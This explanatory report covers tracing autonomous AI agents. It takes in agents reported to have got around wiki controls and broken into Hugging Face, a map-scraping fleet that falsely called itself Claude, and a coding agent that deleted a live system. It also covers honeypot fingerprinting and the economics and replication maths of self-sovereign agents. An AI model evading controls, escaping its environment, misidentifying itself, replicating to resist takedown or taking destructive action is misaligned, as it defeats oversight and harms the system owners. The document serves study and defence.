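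OpenAI then confirmed on X that the agents were its own but did not comment on the details (dpa-AFX, 2026, *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*). It did not identify the model, but knowing the organisation is enough for anyone who wants the agents stopped.

A moderator had been deleting posts since 2 June, and about three months passed before anyone publicly named the operator. Reuters, as quoted by Willison, cited unnamed sources in reporting that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. The company denied a narrower claim, that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. If the Reuters account is right, OpenAI already knew who was behind the agent while the wiki's owner did not.

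After the researchers published their data, others used it to look for more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave it to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and reused phrases. Matching phrases can link a new post to an old one, but only if the phrases are rare. The method also becomes less reliable after the phrases are published, since anyone can copy them. Axios cautioned that most of the finds consisted of only a handful of posts, and that nobody had independently confirmed much of the material.

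The researchers also had to decide whether the wiki agents and the Hugging Face agents were the same group. Fortune (2026) reported that they believed the two were separate, because OpenAI had authorised the wiki agents to use the web, whereas the Hugging Face agents had escaped a closed environment. Comparing the conditions under which each group ran is useful when two groups may share a model, because their writing styles may be too similar to tell them apart.

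### Forty-eight hours with public records

Asymmetric Security, a company that investigates security incidents, tested how much it could learn from public data alone. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours investigating reports that OpenAI agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September. They used archived web requests, preserved wiki messages and the public reports of urlquery, a service that opens suspicious links and records what happens.

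The team found no record of the agents' task, so they inferred it from what the agents kept searching for. Searches for Australian prescription statistics, United Nations trade figures and American university data suggested a research exercise, possibly an evaluation. A surviving DseWiki message contained a request for the same kind of Australian data, which connected the wiki posts with the web requests.

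Majid and colleagues distinguished attempted access from successful access. They found requests for hidden configuration files on a climate-data website but no evidence that the requests worked. They also found access to pre-production systems, which organisations use to test changes before release. Some of these systems returned data, all of it already public as far as the team knew. Some records were missing or inaccessible, so the team could not rule out access to sensitive data based on public information.

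The team started from reports that already named OpenAI, so its findings add more about what the agents did than about who ran them. OpenAI may be able to fill the gaps from its internal logs. If the operator and its logs were gone, the question about sensitive data might never be answered.

### The agents that asked about zoo entrances

On 4 October 2026 the Swarmchasers published a preliminary report on agents that were querying Amap, a Chinese map service owned by Alibaba. The agents sought data such as the share of users who arrived at each entrance of Chengdu Zoo. The group found them through urlquery's public records, which showed 2,048 scans between 28 September and 4 October.

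The best evidence concerned the host. The agents sent their results to temporary inboxes on a public service that reveals the internet address used to create each inbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data*, 15 of the 16 readable inboxes came from Tencent Cloud, and a script had created 13 of them. The remaining inbox came from Iraq and looked like the work of a curious person.

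Curious outsiders were a complication, because anyone who saw an inbox address in the public records could send something to it. The Swarmchasers dealt with this by comparing when requests arrived with when the addresses became public. One request from Tencent Cloud arrived a second after its inbox was created and 35 seconds before the address appeared in public, when only the system that had created the inbox could have known it.

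The model was much harder to identify. Requests passed through a relay named "hysandbox-ats". The "hy" suggested Hunyuan, Tencent's family of models, but whoever runs a relay chooses its name. Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026) reported the group's caveats that outsiders can rent Tencent's cloud and that no record identified a model.

Then the agents apparently read the report. NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* says that one of them used "fleet", a term the researchers had coined. The researchers added text to their web page, invisible to people but readable by software, inviting agents to write in for help with fetching data. Messages began to arrive on 7 October. The researchers asked the agents which model they were, what they were doing and who operated them.

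Several agents answered that they were Claude, Anthropic's model. According to TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'*, one said that Amap had blocked its "Tencent sandbox", a claim consistent with the internet addresses. Another confirmed that it was checking map information but declined to describe its system, citing security.

To check the claim about Claude, the researchers asked 12 models to write programs under similar restrictions and compared the results with 426 programs recovered from the fleet. Exame's *'Eu sou o Claude'* (2026) reports that none of the 426 used capital letters in the opening line that declares an HTML document, while the Claude models tested used them in 79% to 97% of cases. About two-thirds of the fleet's programs fitted on one line, compared with 3% to 10% of Claude's.

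The researchers also asked models who they were. Without configuring instructions, Tencent's Hy3 answered "Claude" in 29 of 36 trials and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 9 of 44. Neither did so in 12 trials in Chinese. A model may learn this answer from training text that another model wrote, or its instructions may tell it to present itself as Claude Code. The researchers thought instructions were the more plausible explanation for the fleet but could not prove it. An agent may therefore misidentify itself without intending to deceive, by repeating what it has absorbed.

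The planted invitation also has problems as evidence. The researchers acknowledged that it was deceptive, and TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* notes that it falsely suggested the service had already helped other agents. Contact with the researchers also changed the agents' later behaviour. The method has a basic limit as a way to find an operator, because an agent has only the information about who runs it that its instructions and surroundings reveal.

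On Friday 16 October, two days after the Swarmchasers' full report, Tencent said the agents had been evaluating other companies' models, had browsed in ways it did not intend, and did not run on Hunyuan. The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* called this apparently the first such acknowledgement by a major Chinese company. It put the number of recorded attempts at 2,818, while other outlets reported "more than 2,600".

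If Tencent is right, the researchers identified the host correctly, but the inference from the relay's name to Hunyuan was wrong. Tencent has an interest in saying that its models were not involved, but an unnamed source close to the company had already told the researchers the same thing, and the coding comparison doesn't contradict it. Nobody has publicly named the models. The agents had an operator throughout, although the source said the project had ended by the time the full report appeared.

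### Identifying the model and its software

The comparison of coding styles in the Amap case had no known error rate. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately a defender can identify an attacking agent's model and harness from the outside. The harness is the software that gives a model its tools, passes on their output and controls how long each command may run.

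Pasquini and colleagues build on the honeypot described earlier, which hid messages to language models in a decoy server. Such messages seem to work less well now. When they planted an instruction asking agents to identify themselves, they got the model's true name in none of 30 runs, and every agent recognised the instruction as an attempt to manipulate it. When they instead made the model's name a required field for using a service that offered passwords and keys, they got the true name in 14 of 15 runs.

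The decoy services also require visitors to write ordinary text, such as a log entry about planned maintenance. Models differ in how they word and organise text, which the researchers call an accent. Their program breaks the text into fragments of two to five characters, gives rare fragments more weight, and averages the results into a fingerprint, *f*. For each known model *m*, it stores an average fingerprint, *T*ₘ, from earlier attacks. The program subtracts the average of all stored examples, μ, from both fingerprints and picks the model with the highest value of cos(*f* − μ, *T*ₘ − μ), which measures how closely the two results point in the same direction.

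Pasquini and colleagues tested 15 models on seven kinds of attack. The combined method identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs on the two decoys that collected both names and text. Accuracy barely changed when they left one harness or one kind of attack out of the training data.

Most of this success comes from agents giving their real names. Style alone identified the right model in 45% of runs on one decoy and 54% on the other. That is far better than the 7% expected from guessing among 15 models, but too low to justify accusing anyone. Names could also mislead, since agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs across three decoys, often the name of a retired model. The first name an agent gave was correct in 76% of runs, and skipping a list of common false names raised this to 89%.

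In a further test, the researchers told six models to give a particular false name. The accuracy of declared names fell from 95% to 8%, while the accuracy of identifying models by style fell only from 81% to 77%. The program had already seen every model, harness and task in this test, which made identification easier. Pasquini and colleagues suggest trusting a declared name only if the program has a stored fingerprint for that model, which restored overall accuracy to 79%. But the false names in the test all belonged to models without a stored fingerprint. An agent that gave the name of a model with one would pass this check.

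Harnesses behave differently, and a decoy can detect the differences from the requests it receives. Some harnesses hide passwords in a tool's output before the model sees it, some cut off slow commands sooner than others, and some run several commands at once. In a test of four harnesses, fixed rules identified the right one in 92% of runs. Claude Opus 5 ran only in Claude Code, so the test cannot separate that model's behavior from the harness's.

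These attacks were simulated, and the decoys identify only agents that try to break into something. Pasquini and colleagues report that an early deployment on the internet has recorded some real attempts, though they describe such findings as sparse so far. One attempt was by DeepSeek-V4.1, which was not among their 15 models.

A correct fingerprint identifies the model but not the person running it. It is most useful when only a few companies sell access to the model, because an investigator then knows whose customer records might identify the account. If the model's weights are public, thousands of people could be running it, and the investigator has to go back to the host. A fingerprint also doesn't show whether the operator is still there, since an agent can keep following an instruction to use a false name after the person who wrote it has died.

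### What an identifier or registry entry proves

Agents could carry identifiers that show who, if anyone, is behind them. A name an agent types into a form is only a claim, as the DseWiki and Amap cases show. A digital credential is stronger evidence because the agent uses a secret key to prove it holds the credential. A registry can then link the credential to a responsible person or company, much as a vehicle register links a number plate to a keeper.

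A genuine credential does not prove which agent is using it if its secret has been exposed. Moltbook briefly left its credentials unsecured, and Ian Ahl of Permiso Security explained, as iAfrica reported, that anyone could take a token and pretend to be another agent. Copying an agent together with its key creates the same problem, since two agents can then present one identity.

Registries also cover only agents that someone has registered, and an identifier helps a website only if visiting agents have to present it. DseWiki had no such requirement, so its moderator would still have seen thousands of invented names even if OpenAI had registered its agents. Cloud companies and inference providers already keep customer records that work as a private register, and these cover agents whose owners would never register them publicly. Whether the companies may or must disclose those records depends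 on the law.

Suppose the freelance programmer had registered his bicycle agent in January with his name, email address and hosting company. When sellers complained in June, the entry would save an investigator most of the work of tracing the agent to him. If the registry had checked his identity, the entry would be good evidence that he had claimed responsibility for the agent in January, but it would not show that he was alive in June, that he still held the key, or that the agent now using the key was the one he had registered.

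An outdated entry can also mislead. A seller who looks up the agent and finds a named owner may assume somebody is supervising it and decide not to complain. The programmer's mailbox may even send an automatic reply. The entry may also still name a company as the owner long after that company has dissolved.

A registry could reduce this problem by asking owners to confirm every year that they still run the agent. If an owner missed a confirmation, someone would check, though the owner may just have forgotten. Confirming would have to require something only the human owner can do. If it only took clicking a link in an email, an agent that reads its owner's mail could renew its own registration for years. The registry could also compare its entries with company registers and, where the law allows, death records, and ask each owner to name a second person who can stop the agent. For the bicycle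 agent, that person might have been the programmer's sister, who would then have known in March that there was an agent to switch off.

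## Measuring whether a system can keep itself running

The bicycle agent has nobody left to switch it off and earns nothing, so it will run until its money is gone. An agent that earns money may never run out, and one that can also start copies of itself may survive the loss of any single server.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for an agent to keep running without people. Its expected earnings must at least cover its running costs, and new copies must start faster than anyone takes copies down. The paper uses these conditions to mark stages toward an agent that no single person or company can stop. Someone monitoring an agent can treat each condition as a quantity to estimate, and a change in either shows whether the agent is becoming more or less likely to stop by itself.

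### Four properties and four levels

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent by four properties. Operational independence means it can carry out tasks and interact with online services without real-time supervision. Resource autonomy means it can obtain and use enough money or computing power to keep running without a fixed human sponsor. Persistence means it can move or copy itself between computers, which makes it hard for any single actor to shut it down. Adaptive capability means it can change its strategies, tools or code when conditions change.

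The paper arranges these properties into four levels. The last column of the table is an inference about what an outsider could measure at each level.

| Level | What the agent can do | What still stops it | What an outsider could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's accounts and money | Ending the process or revoking its credentials | Whether it is active, and who pays |
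| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold its own funds and cover its costs | Shutting down its host or account, whatever its balance | Balance, income and costs |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Start copies on other computers and pass on its keys and memory | Taking copies down faster than new ones start | Starts and takedowns per copy per day |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Change its own methods and code, test the changes and undo bad ones | No single administrator can | How soon activity resumes after a block |

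Real systems need not reach the levels in order. Ordinary malware copies itself onto computers whose owners pay for the electricity, so it can spread without earning money. An agent with a rich sponsor could run for years without being able to copy itself. Measuring each property separately is therefore safer than assigning an agent a level and assuming it lacks the properties of higher levels.

### How long the money lasts

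The revenue condition is E[*R*] ≥ *C*, where E[*R*] is the agent's expected revenue over a chosen period, such as a week, and *C* is the cost of running it over the same period. Qu and colleagues include in *C* the model calls, other paid tools, server rental and storage, transaction fees, and the work wasted on failed attempts.

The revenue condition shows only whether an agent's income covers its costs. The runway, which is the time until its balance reaches zero, is more informative. Suppose an agent has $600, costs $20 a day to run and earns $17 a day. It loses $3 a day, so its money lasts 200 days. It fails the revenue condition throughout but still runs for more than six months. With no income, the $600 would last 30 days.

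When income is close to cost, an observer who misjudges daily income by a dollar or two may be wrong about the end date by months. If the agent earns $16 a day, its money will last 150 days, and if it earns $19, its money will last 600.

The timing of payments also affects how long an agent can keep running. The same agent might receive its income as one payment of $510 every 30 days, which still averages $17 a day. Its $600 runs out on day 30, just as the first payment arrives. That payment lasts until the middle of day 56, and the next is due on day 60. The agent therefore stops for about four days, although based on its average income and costs it should have had months left.

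An agent that earns more than it spends on average can still run out of money through bad luck. If its daily surplus averages *m*, with a standard deviation of *s*, and days are independent, the chance that a balance *B* ever reaches zero is roughly exp(−2*mB*/*s*²). With an average surplus of $1 a day and a standard deviation of $30, an agent that has $600 has about a 26% chance of ever running out, and one that has $300 has about a 51% chance. If income only matches costs on average, the balance will eventually reach zero, though it may take years.

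An agent can also change its costs when its balance is low. Lider's *Kako ubiti AI agenta u manje od dva tjedna* reports that agents on iLands, a platform where they pay for their own computing, often choose DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and it presents the choice as a way to spend less and run for longer. If the agent in the example cut its costs from $20 to $16 a day, it would gain $1 a day instead of losing $3, and it would no longer be projected to run out of money. An observer should recalculate the runway whenever an agent changes its model or host.

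The wallet balance on a public ledger may be only part of an agent's money. The bicycle agent also has a prepaid model account that only the inference provider can see, and the agent will stop working when either that account or the wallet is empty. Incoming money can also include gifts as well as revenue, and regular gifts from the same person suggest that the agent has a sponsor, who may also be its operator.

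### Why an empty balance may mean suspension

An agent that runs out of money stops computing but doesn't necessarily lose its code, memory or keys, so a payment can revive the blockchain agents that Hu and Fangting describe. On iLands, an agent with no balance likewise becomes dormant but keeps its history and assets, according to *iLands launches* (2026), a press release from PawLogic, the company behind the platform.

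Whether an agent can restart depends on who stores it. If the bicycle agent's model account runs out first, the server keeps running with the files in place, and the hourly status reports may continue if a simple script sends them. A payment into the model account would restart the agent. If the server wallet runs out first, the hosting company will probably suspend the server and eventually delete the disk, after which the agent can restart only from a backup.

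A suspended agent may restart without anyone intending it. Its wallet could be refilled by the sale of a novel it had published or the payment of an outstanding invoice it had sent. The agent in the earlier example stopped in the middle of day 56, and a customer paying on schedule would restart it on day 60.

Monitoring records should distinguish between agents that are running, suspended and ended. If an agent's wallet is empty and it has shown no activity for several weeks, investigators should record it only as suspended, since a new payment could let it resume. To record it as ended, they need evidence that nobody can restart it, such as the hosting company's confirmation that it deleted the disk and kept no backup. Until then, an automatic alert can flag payments into the wallet at almost no cost.

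### Copies started and copies taken down

Qu and colleagues write the copying condition as λ_spawn > λ_takedown, meaning that copies start faster than people shut them down. A birth-death model, which biologists use for small populations, turns the two rates into a probability of extinction. In this model, a running copy has a chance λ each day of starting another copy and a chance μ of being taken down, and each of these values is the same for all copies.

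Let *q* be the probability that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. Something happens to the copy sooner or later. With probability μ/(λ + μ) it is a takedown, and the line ends. With probability λ/(λ + μ) it is a new start, after which there are two independent copies and both lines have to disappear, which has probability *q*². So:

*q* = μ/(λ + μ) + *q*² × λ/(λ + μ)

This equation has two solutions, *q* = 1 and *q* = μ/λ, and the smaller one is the extinction probability. With 0.12 starts and 0.10 takedowns per copy per day, *q* is 0.10/0.12, or 0.83. A line that begins with a single copy will probably die out, even though copies start faster than they disappear, because one early takedown can end it. The probability that ten independent lines all die out is 0.83¹⁰, or about 0.16. In this model, acting when there is one copy is far more effective than acting when there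 are ten.

At 0.13 takedowns a day, all copies are certain to disappear eventually, however many there are at the start, but this can take months. Starting from ten copies, there is about an even chance that all are gone by day 73, and an 11% chance that at least one is still running after 200 days. Anyone who stops counting after a few quiet months may therefore miss copies that are still running.

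The two cases differ by only 0.03 takedowns per copy per day, and measuring rates that precisely takes a lot of data. Watching about ten copies for 30 days would provide about 300 copy-days of data, with some 36 starts and 30 takedowns. Starts would then exceed takedowns by an estimated 0.02 per copy per day, with a standard error of about 0.027, so the observer couldn't tell whether the population was growing or shrinking. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 2,200 copy-days, such as ten copies watched for 220 days or a hundred copies for 22 days.

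An agent that moves from one host to another causes a different error, because the observer sees one takedown and one start although the number of copies hasn't changed. If each copy moves 0.10 times a day on average, the observer would record 0.22 starts and 0.20 takedowns per copy per day. The difference is still 0.02, but the estimated extinction probability from ten copies rises from 0.16 to 0.39. To avoid this, the observer has to recognise when a "new" copy is an old one at a new address, perhaps from a key or identifier that it keeps when it moves.

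### Copies that share a host or a wallet

The calculation assumes that each copy's fate is independent of the others', that the rates stay constant, that a new copy can start others immediately, and that money and computing power never run short. All of these assumptions may fail in practice. For instance, takedowns speed up when a defender finds one copy and learns how to recognise the rest, but an agent that adapts to being blocked can slow them down again.

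Copies that share a host can be much easier to eliminate. Suppose all ten copies run under one account at a hosting company that has a 0.10 chance each day of closing the account. Each copy still faces 0.10 takedowns a day, but now they all disappear together. Their eventual extinction is certain, compared with a probability of 0.16 before, and takes ten days on average regardless of the number of copies. An observer who counted ten copies without checking where they ran would badly overestimate how hard they are to stop.

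Copies that share a wallet can also drain it faster than a single copy would. Ten copies that each cost $20 and earn $17 a day lose $30 a day in total, so a shared balance of $600 lasts 20 days, compared with 200 days for one copy. If the number of copies grows by 2% a day, the balance lasts about 17 days. Pooling can help, though, because one profitable copy can support several that lose money.

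Qu and colleagues describe three ways that copies of an AI system could handle the money they earn. Each copy could have its own wallet and keep what it earns. All copies could use one wallet that the developer set up, which would let the developer hinder them by withdrawing the funds. Or each copy could keep a private wallet and send part of any surplus to a wallet it shares with the developer, like a tax. The researchers expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear earlier, because developers have more reason to build them.

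Payments into a common wallet would make early cases easier to watch, because they connect copies that otherwise seem unrelated. If the developer dies, the money may become impossible to withdraw, but the payments remain visible. Whether an outsider could have the funds frozen is a legal question.

### Truth Terminal, Spore.fun and iLands

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that runs a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Qu and colleagues call it a partial form of self-sovereign agent, built to generate revenue. They count Spore.fun, whose agents start successors, among systems still limited in how they earn and adapt. Most such agents depend on a single source of income, typically meme coins, digital currencies that trade mainly on jokes and publicity. That income can vanish if a platform changes its rules or people tire of the joke, so a large balance is weak evidence of future revenue.

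Spore.fun comes closest to the birth-death model in practice. According to Hu and Fangting's summary, an earlier study of the system recorded that some agents survived and others died out under real market pressure, and that descendants behaved differently from one another. With a dated list of every agent's start and end, researchers could estimate birth and death rates from real agents. But the agents share an underlying platform, so their ends may not be independent.

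iLands supplies figures on a much larger scale. PawLogic launched the platform in July 2026, and people use it to create agents that have to pay for their computing in tokens. (These tokens are a unit of account and have nothing to do with the fragments of text that models process.) Smith (2026), who complained that at least six of the agents had contacted him within two days to look for freelance work, shared a post by PawLogic's founder, Kaixin Tang. It gave the price of 1,000 tokens as about $1 and the starting balance as 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. More than 27,000 agents were spending an average of 230 tokens a day, and 173 were in "Deep Rest", the platform's name for suspension.

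About 0.6% of agents were therefore suspended, but this low rate may not mean that the rest could support themselves. At 230 tokens a day, a new agent with no income can run on its starting balance for 13 to 43 days, and the platform had been open for only about six weeks. Tang also acknowledged that the company was paying much of the computing cost. In the beta test, PawLogic observed agents pooling funds and lending to one another, so an agent with a healthy balance may have borrowed the money.

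Later counts are hard to compare. Dagens PS, a Swedish business newspaper, cited company figures of more than 89,000 agents on the platform in early October. iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* gives 77,508 active agents for 23 October, including those in a "low power mode". Many agents may have been suspended between the two counts, or the earlier figure may have included suspended agents. A current count of suspended agents, with the age of each, would settle this and show how many agents keep running after their starting balance runs out.

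iLands lists individual earnings from outside the platform of between $20 and $105. At the average cost of $0.23 a day, a single $25 job would pay for more than three months, so covering costs at the subsidised price doesn't look very difficult. But the site presents these agents as successes. Dagens PS describes two others. Wren offered a local newspaper a 700-word article for $75, and on 29 September its log showed five days of resources left and no earnings so far. Yun had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20.

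iLands agents don't meet the definition of self-sovereign, since one company runs the platform and could presumably stop nearly all of them. They do show how an agent can lose its user while it still has money. One of the featured agents is a co-founder of Sanctuary, which iLands describes as a mutual-aid network for abandoned agents, with shared custody and a public record of every token. If abandoned agents receive donations there, their balances no longer indicate whether their creators still take an interest.

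Public ledger figures suggest that the market between agents is small. ASPERN's *Where agents are being paid* counts 588,846 registrations under ERC-8004, a standard that gives agents an identity on a blockchain, and a total of about $1.0 million settled between agents. That is about $1.70 per registration, which would run an agent for two hours at $20 a day. The comparison is crude because many registered agents may never have run and the total excludes money from human customers. Still, it shows that the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents can pay for themselves.

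### Tests of copying and earning

In a laboratory test from March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues measured whether 32 AI systems could copy themselves (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). Each system combined a different model with the same agent software. The researchers told each system to copy itself onto another machine without telling it how. The system had to gain access to the machine, transfer its code and weights, install and start the model, and start the agent software. The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the copy ran separately and answered requests.

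Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves at least once in ten attempts. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (individual weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion. Pan and colleagues mainly chose models with published weights, because if an agent calls a model on a company's servers, its copy does too, and the company can stop both.

The newest models in this test date from January 2025, and current ones are much more capable, so the results are better read as a minimum. They also don't translate directly into a daily rate, which depends on how often an agent tries. An agent that succeeded in 70% of its attempts would have to try about once every six days to reach 0.12 starts a day. The researchers supplied the target machine, but outside the laboratory an agent would have to find and pay for a suitable one each time. The experiment also provides no takedown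 rate, because nobody tried to find and remove the copies over the following weeks.

Evidence about earning is weaker. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on real freelance projects, in which even leading agents reportedly completed only 2.5% of jobs from start to finish. That result is about a year old and probably understates what agents can do now. In contrast, one developer reported on LinkedIn that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $29 a day. The maker of the model MiniMax M2.5 says it costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $24 a day if it runs continuously. Those earnings and that operating cost would together satisfy the revenue condition, but they come from different systems, and one good week doesn't show that the income would last.

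An agent may complete a job and still lose money on it, particularly if it needs many attempts. A useful test would therefore record the same agent's income and all its costs over several months. Qu and colleagues note that no comprehensive benchmark measures both.

### Inevitable, rare or both

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, considers self-sovereign agents inevitable. He argues that companies want agents to have several of the necessary abilities for commercial reasons, and that others will come with greater intelligence. An agent with a long-term goal also has reason to preserve its money, computing power and copies, because losing them would hinder the goal. Even if some companies train their agents not to do this, they cannot make every other company do the same. Ball also says he has met people, some well funded, who told him they intend to release such agents.

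Ben Hayum also takes the prospect seriously in a 2026 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*, he distinguishes sovereign agents, which try to secure their own survival indefinitely, from the agents that escaped during companies' security tests in the summer of 2026. An agent might become sovereign because someone told it to survive, because its task never ends, or because it concludes that staying running is the best way to complete the task. Hayum cites Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, whose developers claimed to have built an AI that could pay for itself, reproduce and evolve without people. He notes that agents' abilities were still limited then but have since advanced considerably. One of his eight recommendations is that developers and government agencies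 test sovereign agents in secure environments. Such tests could provide the missing rates for copying and takedown.

One objection is that cost and unreliability will keep self-sovereign agents rare. Small mistakes accumulate over long jobs, and an agent that rewrites its own code may break something that used to work. Qu and colleagues accept that these problems help explain why no fully self-sovereign agent existed when they wrote in April 2026. They reply that one profitable niche or occasional good periods may earn an agent enough to keep running.

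Ball predicts that such agents will exist, and the sceptics predict that there won't be many, so their positions conflict less than they seem to. In Hyperdimensional, Ball calls computing cost the only built-in limit on the agents' spread, and he is deeply unsure how many the market will support. He expects competition to push pay for online odd jobs down to subsistence level. An agent at that level earns about what it spends, so ordinary fluctuations will eventually empty its balance. Cheaper computing helps only until competitors get it too. Honest work may therefore produce many agents that run for a while before being suspended, and few that last. Crime could pay better, as Ball expects, but it would also give more people a reason to take the agents down.

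Cost is a much weaker barrier against deliberate release. If someone left an agent $100,000, that would keep it running for more than 13 years at $20 a day, even if it earned nothing and its operator died early on. Such an agent would fail the revenue condition throughout.

No fully self-sovereign agent has been publicly confirmed. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face came close in some respects, but, as Hyperdimensional points out, they didn't copy their weights or try to obtain other computers, and OpenAI could have switched off the machines they ran on. A self-sovereign agent could still exist without being confirmed, since an agent that pays its bills looks like any other customer. Confirming one would require payment records showing that it covers its costs from its own earnings without a sponsor, evidence of a copy running on a machine the agent rented itself, and evidence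 that its activity resumed after someone shut down the original and blocked its usual way of working.

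## Which indicators represent risk

An agent can keep itself running for years without harming anyone. The bicycle agent runs constantly, but the worst it is likely to do is bother people selling saddles. Another agent may have been idle since spring while holding an administrator's password to a company's customer records. Ranking systems by activity would put this agent last because it sends no traffic, yet anyone who managed to start it might be able to copy or delete every record.

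Activity attracts attention because it is easy to count. Participants in the NIST workshops called this problem the "streetlight effect", which Rao and colleagues explain as searching where data is readily available. The participants also raised Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. Suppose a firm judges its departments by how many of their agents have been idle for 60 days. A department could reduce its count to zero by making every forgotten agent run a pointless task once a month, but the agents' passwords would all still work.

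An indicator is a quantity that an observer computes from traces, with a stated threshold and meaning for risk. For example, a nightly count of emails becomes an indicator only when someone states at what count people should act and what harm that count suggests.

### Five groups of indicators

Useful indicators cover the access a system still holds, its capability, its ability to persist, changes in its behaviour, and harm it has already done. The thresholds in the table are illustrative, and no standard sets them. One workshop participant complained that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

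| Group | Measurable example | Threshold for a closer look | Direction that means danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access still held | Working credentials that can move money, change records or grant access to others | One | More |
| Capability | Simulated break-ins that the same model and tools complete, out of ten | One | More |
| Ability to persist | Days the system could keep running without new money | 90 | Longer |
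| Change in behaviour | New outside addresses contacted in a week, compared with the system's own average | Three times the average, or a silent week from an agent that runs daily | Either |
| Harm already done | Losses or injuries that someone has confirmed and traced to the system | One | More |

The access count leaves out credentials that can do little damage, because one administrator's password poses more risk than twenty logins to a weather service. The count also depends on whether each credential still works, which an inventory may not show. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes recording each agent as registered, active, suspended or retired, so that a firm can revoke an agent's access without deleting its history. With that record, any working credential on a retired agent is a warning, even if it can do little damage.

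Capability describes what a system could do with the access it has, or how it could get more. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials while breaking into Hugging Face in July, so a list of their authorized access would have understated the danger. Bollinger and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025 without needing extra access. Assigned a routine bug, it decided that the most efficient fix was to delete and rebuild the live system. An outsider can measure capability only by running the same model with similar tools, which is easiest when the weights are public.

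The natural measures of persistence are the runway and the rates of copying and takedown. A long runway gives other things more time to go wrong, though it does no harm in itself.

Behavioural indicators are the hardest to interpret. A model may respond differently each time it receives the same task, so one night of unusual activity is weak evidence of a problem. A more sensitive alert threshold misses fewer signals but raises more false alarms. A drop in activity can matter as much as a rise, because an agent that stops contacting its usual addresses may have broken down or moved to another server.

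### Leading and lagging indicators

Access, capability and persistence are leading indicators, which change before harm occurs. Confirmed harm is a lagging indicator, which changes afterwards. A change in behaviour may come before harm or be the first sign of harm already under way.

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from the security firm Mandiant in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in less than an hour, costing about $50,000, and disrupted live business transactions. The monthly bill would have shown the loss accurately, but too late to limit it. If the calls came at an even rate, they cost over $800 a minute, so an alarm after five minutes could have limited the loss to around $4,000, provided that somebody could stop the agent at once. Whether the account had a spending limit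 is a leading indicator that anyone with access to its settings could have checked months earlier.

Workshop participants thought current monitoring concentrates on incidents, and asked how to follow systems over the long term instead. Lagging indicators are even slower when a system has no operator, because nobody reads the complaints.

The weakness of leading indicators is that harm usually doesn't follow them. Most agents with dangerous access will never misuse it, so a firm that reviews them all will spend most of its time on agents that would have stayed harmless. Firms can only learn which leading indicators deserve the effort from records of past harm. One participant said that finance already has refined threat models for finding indicators of harm, and that other sectors are still working towards them.

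### How risk rises while the system stays the same

An agent can become much more dangerous when its surroundings change, even if its model and code stay the same for a year. This matters particularly for a system without an operator, because nobody is there to reassess it.

An agent's tools may change while it is idle. Many agents reach their tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. Straiker, a security vendor, tracked more than 17,000 of these servers and found at least one vulnerability in nearly 24% of them, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Straiker Report Highlights Security Risks Across Enterprise AI Agents*. Straiker also warned that one compromised server could affect several types of agent at once. An agent that has been idle for months becomes riskier if an attacker takes over a server it trusts.

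Data and software dependencies create the same problem. Mandiant warns that an attacker can use a trusted agent to explore a company's internal systems by poisoning a data source or tampering with a component the model depends on. Data can also become dangerous just by going out of date. An outsider who can't see the agent may still be able to track some of these changes by following security notices for the components it is known to use.

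The people who use the system may change too. One workshop participant said that whether users are children, doctors or people in elder care "changes the stakes". The security company Token Security found that 28.8% of agentic chatbots (chatbots that can reach company data or services) in its customers' systems were open to the whole organisation. Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* points out that anyone who can use such a chatbot effectively inherits its access. Sharing it with 200 more colleagues increases the risk even if its configuration stays the same.

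An agent may also run on one employee's own access rights. TechRadar's *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, an opinion piece by the marketing chief of the security company Mimecast, argues that the same agent poses different risks depending on who uses it. The author has a commercial interest, but the mechanism is simple enough to accept. If the employee becomes finance director, the agent's access may expand on the day of the promotion.

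Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, their operators review the output less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. A firm could measure this reliance by the share of an agent's recommendations that staff change. If that share falls from 10% to 1% while spot checks find as many errors as before, the staff have probably stopped checking.

### How many agents are dormant

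Arrakis Security, an Israeli start-up, studied thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks in 2026. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180, according to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*. Of all the agents examined, 22.9% had at least one unsecured trigger, meaning the agent could not verify who was starting it. Anyone who knew the right web address could start some of these agents.

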